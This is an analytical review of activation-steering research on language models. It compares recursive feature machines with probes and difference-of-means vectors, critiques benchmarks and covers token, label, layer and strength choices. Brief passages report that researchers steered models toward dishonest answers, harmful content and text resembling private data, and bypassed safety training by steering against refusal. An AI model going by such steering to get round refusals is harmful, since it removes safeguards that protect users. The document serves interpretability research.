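Even if a method perfectly recovered the directions that predict a concept, those directions might not steer the model. In the discussion at the end of *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole and colleagues write that perhaps the most surprising aspect of their results is that directions found by classification also steer. Their main example of the problem is the English and Mandarin one given earlier, and they also illustrate it by drawing two classes as ellipses. A single linear step moves one ellipse onto the other, and a straight line separates them, but their projections onto the direction of the step overlap. The direction that detects a concept could then be very different from the one that steers toward it.

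The argument holds for detectors but not for the difference of means. If adding a vector v turns the distribution of English activations into the Chinese one, the two averages differ by exactly v, whatever the shape of the ellipses. Subtracting the averages therefore recovers v even when the classes overlap heavily along it, as long as the two sets of texts match in everything except language. In the correlated example, adding (2, 0) to every activation without the concept reproduces the other class exactly. Moving along the probe's direction far enough to raise the first coordinate by 2 also lowers the second by 1.6. Only about 3% of activations that really have the concept lie as far from their class's centre as this shifted centre does. The ideal classifier nevertheless gives the shifted centre log-odds of 12.7, compared with 5.6 for the true one.

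The neuroscientist Stefan Haufe and colleagues named the two kinds of direction in 2014, in work on brain imaging. A filter is the direction that best reads out a signal, and a pattern is the direction in which the data move when the signal changes. A linear probe is a filter, and the difference of means is a pattern. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) gives the formula that connects them, in which the covariance of all the activations, both classes together, times the ideal probe equals a multiple of the difference of means. In the correlated example, that covariance is [[2, 0.8], [0.8, 1]], and multiplying it by the probe (5.56, −4.44) gives (7.56, 0). The two directions coincide when the noise is the same in every direction, and they can be far apart when it isn't.

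The pattern is not necessarily the better steering vector. Steering works through the response of the later layers, so it doesn't have to imitate natural activations. Training rewards a language model for using its activations accurately, so the later layers might read a concept much as an ideal classifier would. If so, a push along (0.78, −0.62) would change their reading 1.28 times as fast as an equally long push along (1, 0).

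The main theoretical argument on the other side is a 2023 result by Nora Belrose, which *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) restates. If nobody knows which linear function the model uses to read the concept, the difference of means is the only direction that is certain to push that function the right way. For example, the function 0.5x₁ + x₂ is higher on average when the concept is present, but a push along (0.78, −0.62) lowers it. The guarantee covers the worst case, which may be unrealistic. As a detector, 0.5x₁ + x₂ would be right only about 64% of the time, so a well-trained model would be unlikely to use it.

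Sadeghi and Becker, who work at the Fraunhofer research institute IAIS in Germany and did not develop the RFM, tested which account fits real models. They used a family of directions that runs from the probe to the difference of means:

v ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

In the correlated example, λ = 0 gives (0.78, −0.62), λ = 1 gives (0.93, −0.37), and a very large λ gives (1, 0). The comparison covered two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment, on a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model. Because a larger push has larger effects of every kind, all directions were compared at strengths that disturbed the models' predictions on unrelated text equally.

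In all six combinations of model and concept, detection was best when λ was near the average variance within a class. Steering was best when λ was 10 to 316 times larger, which gives a direction much closer to the difference of means. For truthfulness, the best detector shifted the models' preference for true answers only 21–64% as much as the difference of means did. For sentiment, the best detector steered about as well as the difference of means, and a direction from an intermediate λ steered 27–56% better, but that advantage disappeared in two of the three models when the probe and the steering used the same texts. The angle between the best detector and the difference of means was 63 to 76 degrees in these models, much larger than in the worked example.

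*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) reports a compatible result using a different approach. It restricts probes to directions along which changing the activation has a large effect on later layers. This lowered median detection accuracy only from 93.8% to 90.4% and substantially improved steering, often to about the level of the difference of means. Ordinary probes evidently rely in part on differences that the rest of the model hardly uses. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) also reports steady improvement when moving from filter to pattern, though on Waterbirds, an image benchmark in which bird type is correlated with background.

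These findings count against the idea that later layers read concepts like an ideal classifier, at least for truthfulness, though none of them involves an RFM. The worked example suggests that an RFM should behave like a probe, but one fitted with a strong penalty and few prompts may be closer to the difference of means. No theorem predicts where an RFM will fall between the two for a given bandwidth, penalty and number of rounds. The inventors' trials don't settle the English–Chinese case either, since all five methods they compared performed about equally well on translation between human languages.

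The assumption that adding one vector can move a whole class of activations to the other class may also fail. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that difference-of-means steering works more reliably when the differences between individual pairs of activations point in similar directions. When they don't, their average represents them poorly, and a more complex method of choosing one direction may not help.

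### From the predictor to the language model

The AGOP contains the gradients of a predictor that the researcher fitted to labels. Steering depends on a different function, the one from activations to the language model's output. For a small push of strength s along v, the change in the output scores is approximately

s · Jv

where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the output scores with respect to the activation. J appears nowhere in the fitting of an RFM. A theorem about the AGOP can therefore imply successful steering only with a further assumption, that the language model and the fitted predictor are sensitive to the same directions. That is something to measure in each model.

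A vector can steer a model successfully without being the direction the model uses. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, point out that if Ju = 0 for some vector u, then v and v + u have the same first-order effect, so many different vectors can steer equally well. The logic is sound, but J varies with the prompt, so Ju = 0 would have to hold for every prompt. Their experiments are less convincing. Adding random vectors at right angles to v barely changed the scores, but they did not check that Ju was zero for these vectors. For sentiment in a Llama model, two vectors with a cosine of −0.54 produced similar scores, but this may mean that neither had much effect.

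The first-order formula also applies only to small pushes, and practical ones are often large. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports that steering vectors strong enough to make Llama and Qwen models perform simple word tasks were much larger than the changes that occur naturally in their activations. In one test, the answer labels changed but the task did not. The unsteered models followed the new labels. The steering vector's effect did not reverse with the labels, though it should have if the vector had made the models carry out the task.

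## Steering experiments that compare extraction methods

The theory doesn't settle how well an RFM's vectors steer compared with those from simpler methods, so this has to be tested by changing only the extraction method and keeping the prompts, model and layers the same. Beaglehole and colleagues ran the first such trials of the RFM for their February 2025 preprint, comparing it with least-squares linear regression, logistic regression, the difference of means and PCA on the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. The RFM led by a wide margin in one test, but in most of the others at least one simpler method did as well.

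### Translating Python into JavaScript

The vectors came from half-finished rewrites of a few hundred solutions to programming exercises from LeetCode. To test them, the team gave the model a Python program and told it to write a different version that did the same thing. The instruction did not mention JavaScript, so the vector alone had to cause the change of language. The team added the vector at every layer, tried five strengths from 0.4 to 0.8 on Llama and six from 4 to 9 on Gemma, and kept the best.

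To score each attempt, a simple script first counted the words and symbols typical of each language, such as "elif" for Python and "const" for JavaScript. The attempt failed if the JavaScript markers did not outnumber the Python ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o then rated each remaining translation from 1 to 5. The table shows the average ratings, along with those for a test on human languages, which are averaged here over Mandarin, German and Spanish.

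| Method | JavaScript, Llama (max. 5) | JavaScript, Gemma (max. 5) | Human languages, Llama (max. 4) | Human languages, Gemma (max. 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFM | 4.34 | 4.56 | 3.85 | 3.88 |
| Linear regression | 1.22 | 4.56 | 3.84 | 3.82 |
| Logistic regression | 3.83 | 4.53 | 3.85 | 3.89 |
| Difference of means | 2.61 | 1.38 | 3.85 | 3.90 |
| PCA | 1.01 | 1.00 | 3.86 | 3.87 |

On Llama, the RFM beats logistic regression by half a point and the other three methods by 1.7 to 3.3 points. Even the smallest of these gaps is probably not due to chance. The ratings of individual programs had a standard deviation of 1.09 for the RFM and 1.28 for logistic regression, so with only 100 test programs the standard error of the difference would be about 0.17. On Gemma, the RFM and the two linear probes are within 0.03 points of each other.

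Beaglehole and colleagues conclude that the regression methods beat PCA and the difference of means. That holds on Gemma, where linear regression tied for first, but on Llama linear regression scored less than half as much as the difference of means. The reason for this difference is unclear.

The Llama results also give little support to the idea that the RFM outperforms the probes because its predictor is nonlinear. Linear and logistic regression both fit a linear function of the activation, but their ratings differ by 2.6 points, about five times the gap between logistic regression and the RFM. The loss function and penalty evidently matter a lot, and the RFM differs from the probes in those too.

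The difference of means did much worse here than in Sadeghi and Becker's trials, which tested truthfulness and sentiment rather than translation. Those trials also matched steering strengths by their side effects, while Beaglehole and colleagues kept whichever strength gave the best translations. A ranking of methods from one kind of concept may not carry over to another.

To check GPT-4o's ratings, the team ran 15 randomly selected programs that it had rated 5 out of 5. Fourteen ran and passed at least five test cases each, and the last did so after the team removed an extra curly brace. This is good evidence that a top rating usually means a working program, although with only 15 programs, the true share of top-rated programs that work could plausibly be as low as 68%. The team didn't check programs with lower ratings, so it is unclear whether GPT-4o rated some of them too low.

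A Java translation could also have passed both scoring steps. GPT-4o's instructions did not name JavaScript, and some of the markers that the script counted as JavaScript, such as "null" and "else if", are just as common in Java. The published examples are in JavaScript, so this probably made little difference.

### Translating between human languages

For human languages, the training prompts again contained half-finished translations. The test used 100 English statements and questions written by OpenAI's o1 model. The steered model had to give another version of each sentence with the same meaning, and GPT-4o rated the result from 1 to 4.

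All five methods came close to the maximum rating. The largest gap between any two methods in any language was 0.13 points, for Mandarin on Gemma, which is less than two standard errors. PCA, which almost never produced JavaScript, had the highest rating in three of the six combinations of model and language. The RFM tied for first in one and was slightly behind the leader in the other five.

The test was too easy to rank the methods. GPT-4o graded under lenient instructions not to penalise awkward or excessive wording, and every method averaged more than 3.7 out of 4, so a better method could not be distinguished from the rest. The results do show that simple subtraction is enough to make these models switch between common languages, so fitting an RFM is unnecessary for that task.

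It is unclear why JavaScript was so much harder. The instruction to rewrite a program may strongly bias the model toward the original language, so the vector would have to be more precise to overcome that bias. Beaglehole and colleagues did not test this.

### How fair the comparison was

The same team invented the RFM, chose the tasks, wrote the prompts and ran the baselines. Researchers usually know their own method best and have more reason to investigate its failures, so they often look for a bug when it does poorly but accept a poor result from a baseline. This can bias the comparison without any bad faith.

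The tuning was uneven. For each layer, the team tested 30 combinations of settings for the RFM and 11 penalties for linear regression, but left logistic regression at its software library's default settings. Logistic regression also came closest to the RFM on Llama, and the half-point gap is weak evidence for the RFM because a different penalty might close it. Tuning might also make no difference, since the team chose settings by how well the predictor detected the concept, and telling Python from JavaScript is easy.

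Another concern is that all the methods produced vectors of length one, and the Llama tests covered only strengths between 0.4 and 0.8. A vector that points only partly toward JavaScript may need a higher strength, so a method that worked best at 1.2 would appear to fail. The preprint also describes no separate set of prompts for choosing the strength, so the best setting may have scored well partly by chance on the test programs, which would inflate every method's rating somewhat.

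The trial still shows that RFM vectors steer both models, which nobody could have known from the theory. PCA, as applied in this trial, is very unlikely to be a good way to find a JavaScript vector, because no reasonable change in judging would raise a rating of 1.01 to 4.34. The trial can't show that the RFM is better than a carefully tuned logistic probe. The most useful evidence on this question would be a replication by people with no stake in either method, who tune both equally and choose the steering strengths on separate prompts.

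The RFM's main strength may be its reliability. Across the eight combinations of model and target language, it had the highest rating outright in only one and tied for the highest in two, but it never failed. Logistic regression didn't fail either. Linear regression, the difference of means and PCA each did well on human languages but failed on JavaScript in at least one model.

### Isaac Newton, Cam Newton and the riverbank

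The other comparisons in the preprint are examples without scores. The best-known uses vectors that separate Isaac Newton from Cam Newton. Beaglehole and colleagues asked Llama three questions and printed its answers when steered with the RFM, PCA and linear regression. For each method they tried six strengths, from 0.3 to 0.8, and two choices of layers, all of them or all but the last five.

When asked what Newton is known for, the model steered with the RFM's Cam Newton vector described the quarterback of the Carolina Panthers and got the details of his career right. With PCA, it described a basketball champion with the Los Angeles Lakers. With linear regression, it said Newton formulated the laws of motion and invented the baseball in 1876. When asked whether Newton was born in America, the model said he was born in Atlanta, Georgia, with RFM. With PCA, it said Isaac Newton was born in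 Massachusetts, and with linear regression it described a football player who does not exist.

The third question asked for Cam Newton's accomplishments, and the vectors steered the model toward Isaac Newton. Linear regression did as well as the RFM on this question. Both answers described an English scholar, still called Cam Newton, and credited him with one of Isaac Newton's books. The RFM answer gave his year of birth as 1646, about three years after Isaac Newton was born. Across the three questions, the team labeled all three PCA answers and two of the linear regression answers incorrect, and none of the RFM answers.

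These answers suggest that the RFM found a more specific direction, but three questions are too few to show it. Each method had 12 settings, and the paper doesn't state a rule for choosing among them, so readers can't tell how typical the printed answers are. The figure also leaves out logistic regression, whose results on JavaScript were closest to the RFM's.

The preprint compares the RFM with logistic regression on poetry. It used 100 pairs of plain and poetic sentences to find the vectors, and three everyday questions to test them. RFM steering turned advice about a cold into short stanzas with occasional rhymes. At lower strengths, logistic regression left the answers as ordinary lists. In another setting, its lines became shorter and more verse-like, but one of the three answers was empty because the model stopped before writing anything. This would be expected from a vector with a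 narrow usable range of strengths, though the evidence is again only a handful of answers.

Steering with an RFM vector can also make an answer factually wrong. In another test, the team found vectors for the two meanings of "bank" and steered Llama toward the river meaning. When asked which kind of bank a teller went to, Llama said a riverbank and explained that a teller is someone who studies the environment. A judge that checked only for the river concept would have counted this as a success.

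The preprint's other examples show only RFM steering, without comparing methods. Llama wrote in Shakespearean English, took either American party's side on political questions and, when steered with a vector for classical mechanics, explained bird flight in terms of feedback control. For the political answers, the team skipped the last seven layers in some cases and the last thirteen in others, so they evidently chose the layers to suit the example. They also steered the model toward harmful answers and toward text that looked like private personal data.

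### Steering a rating up and down

To test the sentiment vector from the star-rated appliance reviews, Beaglehole and colleagues had o1 list 100 things that people might review. They asked Llama and Gemma to review an average version of each one, and varied the steering strength from strongly negative to strongly positive. The average rating moved between the bottom and the top of the scale, including intermediate values. Each review stayed specific to its item, and in one case the model praised a student's poor homework.

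The team presents this as an advantage over methods that need yes-or-no labels, but the experiment doesn't show that graded labels produce a better vector. Steering strength is already a continuous setting, so a vector from a split into good and bad reviews might move the ratings just as smoothly. Testing that would take a second vector from the same reviews with the middle ratings left out. The preprint also doesn't compare the RFM with linear regression on this task.

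The averages also don't show how the ratings were distributed. An average of 3 stars could mean that most reviews were lukewarm, or that half were raves and half were complaints. Beaglehole and colleagues infer that sentiment lies roughly on a continuum in the activations, which requires most of those reviews to be lukewarm. The distribution of ratings at each steering strength would settle the question, but the two reviews they print in full are from the extremes.

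### Two concepts at once

To steer toward two concepts together, one adds their vectors before steering. At each layer the combined vector is

c = a·c₁ + b·c₂

and the model's activations receive ε·c, where ε is the steering strength. For poetry and dishonesty, Beaglehole and colleagues used a = 1.2, b = 1.0 and ε = 0.4, which amounts to a strength of 0.48 for poetry and 0.40 for dishonesty. If the two vectors are at right angles, the total push has length 0.62, well within the range that the team used for single concepts.

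When two concept vectors overlap, adding one also changes the projection on the other. If the cosine between them is ρ, the projection on c₁ rises by ε(a + bρ). In this example, the projection on the poetry vector would rise by 0.60 instead of 0.48 if ρ were 0.3, and by only 0.36 if ρ were −0.3. This is one reason the weights need adjusting for each pair, and the team used different weights, 1.0 and 0.5, for Shakespearean English and harmful content.

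In their clearest example, the prompt was what the model would say if its mother noticed a cookie missing from the jar. Unsteered, Llama admitted that it might have knocked the jar over. Steered with the dishonesty vectors, it blamed a cookie fairy. Adding Shakespearean English produced a mock-Elizabethan story about a thieving mouse, and adding poetry produced a poem that blamed aliens.

Beaglehole and colleagues wrote that, as far as they knew, no other method could steer toward several concepts at once by adding their vectors at every layer. They cite two earlier papers that reported failing to steer with sums of vectors at the same layer, but those papers tested other behaviours, such as the format or length of an answer and performance on yes-or-no questions. The team did not test the claim directly by adding difference-of-means or logistic vectors for poetry and dishonesty. If those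 sums also work, the result is due to the concepts and the choice of layers, not to anything specific to the RFM.

### The 512-concept benchmark

For the *Science* paper of February 2026, the team tested 512 concepts, because a few tasks can't show how often a method works. The concepts in a class share a form, such as "afraid of X" or "lover of X", so it is easy to produce many of them and use similar instructions for all. The score is the percentage of concepts that the judge model passes.

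The large number of concepts makes the score precise. If a method works on 75% of such concepts, the standard error with 512 of them is about 1.9 percentage points, so a difference of ten points between two methods is very unlikely to be chance. But concepts in the same class are similar, and a method that works for the fear of buttons will probably work for the fear of marriage. The result is therefore better evidence about other fears than about kinds of concept that the benchmark does not include.

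All five classes describe a speaker's fears, loves, knowledge, identity or mood. None of them is a task with a right answer, as the JavaScript test was, and the methods differed most on that test. A high score shows that a vector can make a model play a part, but a method that does this well could still be poor at changing how the model solves a problem.

The labelled prompts also make the test easier than it looks, because the vector only has to reproduce the effect of the persona prefixes that Davarmanesh and colleagues use, which are instructions the model can already follow. The benchmark therefore does not measure whether steering can bring out something that a prompt can't.

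Trying several steering strengths can also raise scores. Suppose a judge wrongly passes 5% of unsuccessful answers, a researcher tries six strengths, and a concept counts as steered if the answer at any strength passes. If the errors are independent, about 26% of the concepts that the method can't steer would pass (1 − 0.95⁶). Choosing the strength on some questions and scoring it on others removes most of this effect.

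Despite these limits, the benchmark is the best available test for comparing versions of one method, because the concepts and scoring stay the same. Later changes to the extraction procedure raised the score on Llama-3.1-8B to about 95%. Only about 26 concepts remain unsteered, so this model will be of little use for comparing further improvements.

### Larger models, newer models and prompting

The *Science* paper also covers some of the largest open models, and UC San Diego quotes the team's observation that "newer and larger LLMs were more steerable". The preprint could not have shown this because it tested steering only on models with 8 or 9 billion parameters.

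The trend has several possible explanations. Larger models may represent each concept with something closer to a single direction. They may also be better at keeping an answer coherent while their activations are disturbed, so more of their steered answers pass the judge. Newer models also follow instructions better, which would sharpen the difference between prompts with and without a persona and make the vector easier to find. Size, age and training all change together from one model to the next, so comparing existing models can't separate these explanations. It could help to measure how strongly each model expresses the persona from the prompt alone, and how much of that effect the vector recovers.

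Whichever explanation is right, the trend matters for safety because, if it continues, people with access to the activations of a capable open model will find it easier to change its behaviour, for good or harmful purposes. UC San Diego reports that the method could strengthen political bias and a conspiracy mindset, and that one steered model described a satellite image of the Earth as part of a NASA cover-up. The team also bypassed models' safety training by steering against refusal. According to the account, it is unclear whether the personal data in some steered answers were real or made up.

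The team's strongest claim for steering is that it can do things prompting can't. Radhakrishnan told MIT News that the method can activate concepts "in ways that prompting cannot give you answers to". As evidence, UC San Diego cites improvement on narrow tasks, such as translating Python into C++. This is a more demanding test than the JavaScript one, because when the prompt already names the target language, steering can help only by improving the translation. In the JavaScript test, the prompt never asked for JavaScript, so a plain request might have worked just as well.

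How much this shows depends on how much effort went into the prompt. If a researcher tries six steering strengths and reports the best, a fair comparison should also try at least six differently worded prompts, then test the best strength and the best prompt on new programs. The size of the gain also matters, but UC San Diego's account does not give it. A gain of a few points might disappear with a better prompt, while a large one would support the team's broader conclusion that models "know more than they express in responses".

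## Experiments that vary the token, the labels, the layers and the strength

The trials in the previous section changed only the extraction method. In two studies from 2026, Davarmanesh and colleagues varied the token, the labels and the layers, and Hsu and colleagues varied the steering strength. Both teams include at least one of the RFM's inventors, but they also ran simpler extraction methods under some of the same conditions, so readers can check how much of the improvement depends on the RFM.

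### Which token to read

Chat models use a fixed prompt format. In Llama's format, every prompt ends with the same four tokens, which mark where the model's answer begins: a marker that opens a header, the word "assistant", a marker that closes the header, and a line break. Since these tokens never change, their activations differ between prompts almost entirely because of what attention has brought in from the earlier text.

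Davarmanesh and colleagues extracted RFM vectors from each of these tokens in Llama-3.1-8B and scored them on the 512-concept benchmark, using yes-or-no labels. The last row gives the scores (in percent) for a token that their procedure picked automatically.

| Token | Fears | Lovers of places | Personas | Experts | Moods | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening marker | 74.5 | 76.7 | 46.4 | 36.3 | 72.5 | 61.3 |
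| "assistant" | 9.3 | 6.7 | 24.7 | 13.5 | 78.8 | 26.6 |
| Closing marker | 10.3 | 20.0 | 62.5 | 54.7 | 99.0 | 49.3 |
| Line break | 12.1 | 23.3 | 33.4 | 33.9 | 96.9 | 39.9 |
| Chosen by attention | 72.7 | 77.9 | 62.7 | 78.6 | 99.0 | 78.2 |

Earlier researchers read the closing marker for every concept. At that token, the RFM scores 99% on moods but 10.3% on fears. At the opening marker, two tokens earlier, the score for fears rises to 74.5%, but the score for experts falls from 54.7% to 36.3%. Testing only the closing marker would wrongly suggest that Llama has no usable direction for most fears.

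The automatic choice relies on the model's attention weights, which add up to one for each token. A token's attention to the prefix is the share that goes to the words of the persona instruction:

a(t) = Σⱼ A(t, j), summed over the tokens j in the prefix

where A(t, j) is the weight that token t gives to token j. For each layer, the procedure takes the token that attends most to the prefix, on the reasoning that a token which draws heavily on the instruction probably carries what it says. The team could take either the highest attention over all the training prompts or the average, and the highest worked better (78.2% against 73.1% for the RFM). The choice can change between neighbouring layers. For Aristotle on Llama-3.3-70B, the procedure picked the closing marker at layer 17 and the line break at layer 18.

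This saves the researcher from running steering trials for every token, but trial and error would achieve most of the gain. Picking the best of the four tokens for each class gives an average of 73.5%, and the experts account for the rest.

The percentages are averages over questions, so a score of 78.2% does not mean that 78.2% of concepts work. The team asked five questions per concept, steered each answer at several strengths, had GPT-4o pass or fail every answer, and kept the best result for each question. The best strength can differ between questions, so a user who must choose a single strength should expect a lower score.

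The next table compares the extraction methods, again in percent and averaged over the five classes. The last column shows the results after a change in the labels, which the next subsection explains.

| Method | Closing marker | Best single token | Chosen by attention | Chosen by attention, with attention labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFM | 49.3 | 61.3 | 78.2 | 94.8 |
| Difference of means | 42.1 | 49.4 | 74.4 | not tested |
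| PCA | 40.9 | 49.1 | 73.8 | not tested |
| Logistic regression | 44.6 | 55.1 | 69.7 | not reported |
| Linear regression | 40.2 | 40.2 | 50.8 | 83.5 |

Choosing the token by attention helped every method, adding 32 points to the difference of means and 29 to the RFM. With the token chosen this way, the difference of means, the simplest method, beat the RFM at its best fixed token by 13 points.

At the same chosen token, the RFM scored only 3.8 points higher than the difference of means, and nearly all of that gap came from the class of experts, where it scored 78.6% against 61.0%. The difference of means did slightly better on fears, and PCA did better on both fears and places. The RFM may be useful for concepts like "demographer" or "number theorist", which must be told apart from many similar ones, but the benchmark has only one class of that kind.

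### Labels that measure attention

A prefix doesn't affect every prompt equally. Davarmanesh and colleagues give the example of telling a model to play someone who is afraid of snakes, then asking for either its greatest fear or the colour of the sky. The instruction should change the first answer a lot and may not change the second at all, but with yes-or-no labels, both prompts get a 1.

The team replaced the label 1 with the chosen token's attention to the prefix at that layer, so a prompt where 60% of the token's attention is on the prefix gets the label 0.6. Prompts without the prefix keep the label 0.

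A small example shows how the labels can change the direction a method finds. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation is 1 if the prompt has a prefix and 0 if not, and the second measures how active the concept is. Of two prompts with the prefix, one brings out the concept and has activation (1, 1), and the other doesn't bring it out and has activation (1, 0). Two prompts without the prefix both have activation (0, 0). With labels 1, 1, 0 and 0, a least-squares probe fits the data perfectly with the direction (1, 0), which detects only the prefix. The difference of means gives (1, 0.5), which is better but still mostly reflects the prefix. With labels 0.6, 0, 0 and 0, the probe's direction becomes (0, 1), which depends only on the concept.

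The results partly fit this explanation. Linear regression did worst with yes-or-no labels and gained most from the change, rising from 50.8% to 83.5%, while the RFM rose from 78.2% to 94.8%. The logistic regression result fits the explanation less well. With a weak penalty, logistic regression would also return (1, 0) in the example, but it scored 69.7% with yes-or-no labels.

The missing entries in the table make the RFM harder to judge. The difference of means and PCA need yes-or-no labels, but one could easily adapt the difference of means by weighting each prefixed prompt by its attention score before averaging. In the example, this gives (1, 1), which is closer to the concept than (1, 0.5). Until this weighted version is tested, it is unclear how much of the 94.8% requires a nonlinear predictor.

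The runs with attention labels tried ten steering strengths and those with yes-or-no labels tried six, which gave the attention labels more chances to pass. When the team reran the yes-or-no labels with all ten strengths, the average hardly changed (78.4%), but the score for lovers of places fell from 78% to 73%. Adding strengths can't lower the best score unless the vectors, the answers or the judge's verdicts vary between runs. A difference of a few points within one class, such as most of those between the RFM and the difference of means, could therefore be noise.

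Attention labels did not always help on larger models. They raised the score on Llama-3.3-70B from 74.7% to 83.0% but lowered it on Llama-3.1-70B from 83.0% to 72.5%. With three times as many prompts (1,200), the two kinds of label scored about the same on Llama-3.1-70B, at 84.3% for attention and 83.4% for yes-or-no. On Llama-3.3-70B the attention labels led by 14 points, though their strengths went up to 0.58, compared with 0.45 for the yes-or-no labels. Davarmanesh and colleagues conclude that more data helps attention labels and hurts yes-or-no labels, but it hurt yes-or-no labels only on Llama-3.3-70B.

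The paper reports that Qwen models improved too, but some of its examples of the improved method are odd. When steered toward a love of Bogotá or Cairo with attention labels, Qwen2.5-14B named Hangzhou, a city in China, as its favourite place both times.

Both changes also need a prefix to measure attention to. The experiments that separated Isaac Newton from Cam Newton had no instruction prefix, because the label depended on the topic of the text. A researcher with that kind of data would have to choose the token and grade the labels another way.

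### Which layers to steer

Earlier researchers steered either nearly all the layers or a range they picked by hand. Davarmanesh and colleagues instead rank the layers with a permutation test of whether the chosen token attends to the prefix more than it would by chance.

Each layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 32 attention heads, each with its own weights. For one prompt and one head, the test sums the chosen token's attention to the prefix. It then shuffles the weights among the earlier tokens 500 times and recomputes the sum each time. It leaves out the prompt's first token, which attracts a lot of attention whatever the text is about. The head counts as significant if about 1% of the shuffles or fewer reach the real total. A layer's concept enrichment score is the average number of significant heads per prompt, which would be about 0.3 by chance alone.

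To test the ranking, the team steered 25 concepts using only the k highest-ranked layers or only the k lowest-ranked ones, for every possible k. The highest-ranked layers worked much better. On Llama-3.1-8B, though, steering all the layers worked best. On Llama-3.3-70B, steering about 70 of the 80 layers worked best, and steering about half did comparably well. Layer selection did not contribute to the 94.8% score on the smaller model, because the team steered every layer except the first to get it. Layer selection may be more useful for limiting side effects, because it leaves half of a large model's layers unsteered with little loss in performance.

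The comparison with the lowest-ranked layers is also a weak test of the ranking. On Llama-3.1-8B, the scores are high in the middle layers (5 to 20) and close to zero in the first few and last few, so simply steering the middle layers would beat steering the lowest-ranked ones too.

In larger models, by contrast, only a small share of the layers has high scores. These layers are toward the front of Llama-3.3-70B and toward the back of Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B. For personas and lovers of places, the Llama model has two groups of high-scoring layers, one between layers 10 and 40 and another between 65 and 75. Fears, places and moods have similar profiles, while the profiles of experts and personas vary more from concept to concept.

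Enrichment scores show where a model looks up the persona instruction, but the model may use the concept elsewhere. The steering test covers only the two Llama models, so it is unclear whether the late layers of the Qwen models are the best ones to steer.

In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) found that the layer matters for simple methods too. He tested difference-of-means steering on five models with 24 yes-or-no concepts. His diagnostic takes the matrix that a model uses to turn its final activations into token scores and applies it to the activations of earlier layers. It needs no training, and its highest value across the layers correlates with how well steering works (0.86 to 0.91). On two small models, steering at the layer chosen with the diagnostic redirected the text, while steering at the middle layer, the usual default, had no effect.

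The best layer could depend on the prompt. *Where to Steer* (2026) constructs a tiny model with two layers and four inputs, in which steering works best at layer 1 for two inputs and at layer 2 for the other two. Steering at the wrong layer pushes the output away from the target. This proves only that such a case can exist. The example also requires a nonlinear model, because in a linear model one layer would be best for every input.

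*Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026) reports a related problem with late layers. It trains vectors to reproduce the improvement a model gets from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. A fixed vector recovers most of the improvement at low and middle layers but much less near the output. The late vectors favour particular words, such as those that introduce a contrast or a second thought. These words help only at some points in an answer, but a fixed vector pushes toward them equally at every token.

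### A strength that depends on the activation

The 512-concept scores avoid this problem by using the best strength for each question. A user can't do that, and can't reuse a strength from another model either. For example, Davarmanesh and colleagues used strengths of 0.55 to 1 on Llama-3.1-8B and 15 to 21 on Qwen2.5-32B.

Hsu and colleagues let each activation determine its own strength. Their method, contextual linear activation steering (CLAS), replaces the fixed number with a linear function of the activation h:

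new h = h + (c · h + b) v

Here v is the concept vector, and c and b are learned separately for each layer. The paper writes c and b as a single "sensing vector". If c is zero, this is ordinary steering with strength b. If c = −v, the strength is b minus the projection of h on v, so every activation ends up with a projection of exactly b, which fixed-strength steering can't do. In the example from the first section, where h = (2, 1, 5) had a projection of 2, the strength would be b − 2, and an activation with a projection of 0.5 would get a strength of b − 0.5.

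To learn c and b, the team freezes the language model and the concept vectors and collects ten example answers that show the behaviour, paired with prompts that don't ask for it. For instance, a C++ answer is paired with a programming problem that names no language. Gradient descent then adjusts c and b to make the example answers more probable, and ten further examples determine when to stop. On Llama-3.1-8B, the method learns about 131,000 numbers from ten answers, although each answer supplies a training signal at every token. Training took 195 seconds per task, about a twentieth of the time needed to search for a fixed strength, because the model never has to generate text.

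The test used their 11 tasks, with 50 new prompts each, on one Qwen model and three Llama models with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters. The table gives the average score over all the tasks, in percent.

| Vector | Strength | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-1B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFM | fixed | 65.1 | 74.4 | 73.8 | 51.3 | 66.2 |
| Logistic regression | fixed | 66.3 | 76.3 | 74.3 | 55.1 | 68.0 |
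| Difference of means | fixed | 69.0 | 74.6 | 75.9 | 46.8 | 66.6 |
| RFM | CLAS | 86.5 | 88.0 | 83.6 | 58.9 | 79.3 |
| Logistic regression | CLAS | 80.2 | 83.6 | 81.6 | 58.9 | 76.1 |
| Difference of means | CLAS | 82.2 | 87.2 | 77.5 | 58.6 | 76.4 |
| Random | fixed | 32.0 | 35.6 | 24.7 | 22.9 | 28.8 |
| Random | CLAS | 72.4 | 65.6 | 63.1 | 46.5 | 61.9 |

At a fixed strength, the RFM did not score highest on any of the four models and scored lowest of the three extraction methods on three of them. The differences are too small to rank the methods, since the standard error of the gap between two average scores is roughly 1.4 points. But this test by the RFM's own inventors, on 11 varied tasks, shows no advantage over subtracting two averages.

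CLAS improved every extraction method, by 8 points for logistic regression, 10 for the difference of means and 13 for the RFM. The RFM then had the highest average, about three points ahead of the others, and its lead was largest on Qwen. Repeating the training with four random seeds changed the RFM's scores by less than two points per model, so the lead is probably real for these tasks. The quality of the direction may matter more once the strength is right, but the paper doesn't test this.

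The gain depends on making the strength a function of the activation. When the team trained one fixed strength per layer on the same ten answers, the average score was 48.8%, compared with 66.2% from a simple search over a single strength. They also tested an earlier method, dynamically scaled activation steering, which uses a small classifier at each layer to decide how far to apply a common strength. It did about as well as a fixed strength. Hsu and colleagues attribute this partly to the classifier learning when to steer, whereas CLAS learns how much steering produces the right answer.

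They also returned to the JSON test described earlier and asked for opposite behaviours in the two edited versions, such as simple vocabulary in one and complex vocabulary in the other. No fixed strength produced both, and none can when the sign of the strength determines the behaviour. CLAS produced both on all four models and copied the third version almost perfectly.

### Comparison with fine-tuning and prompting

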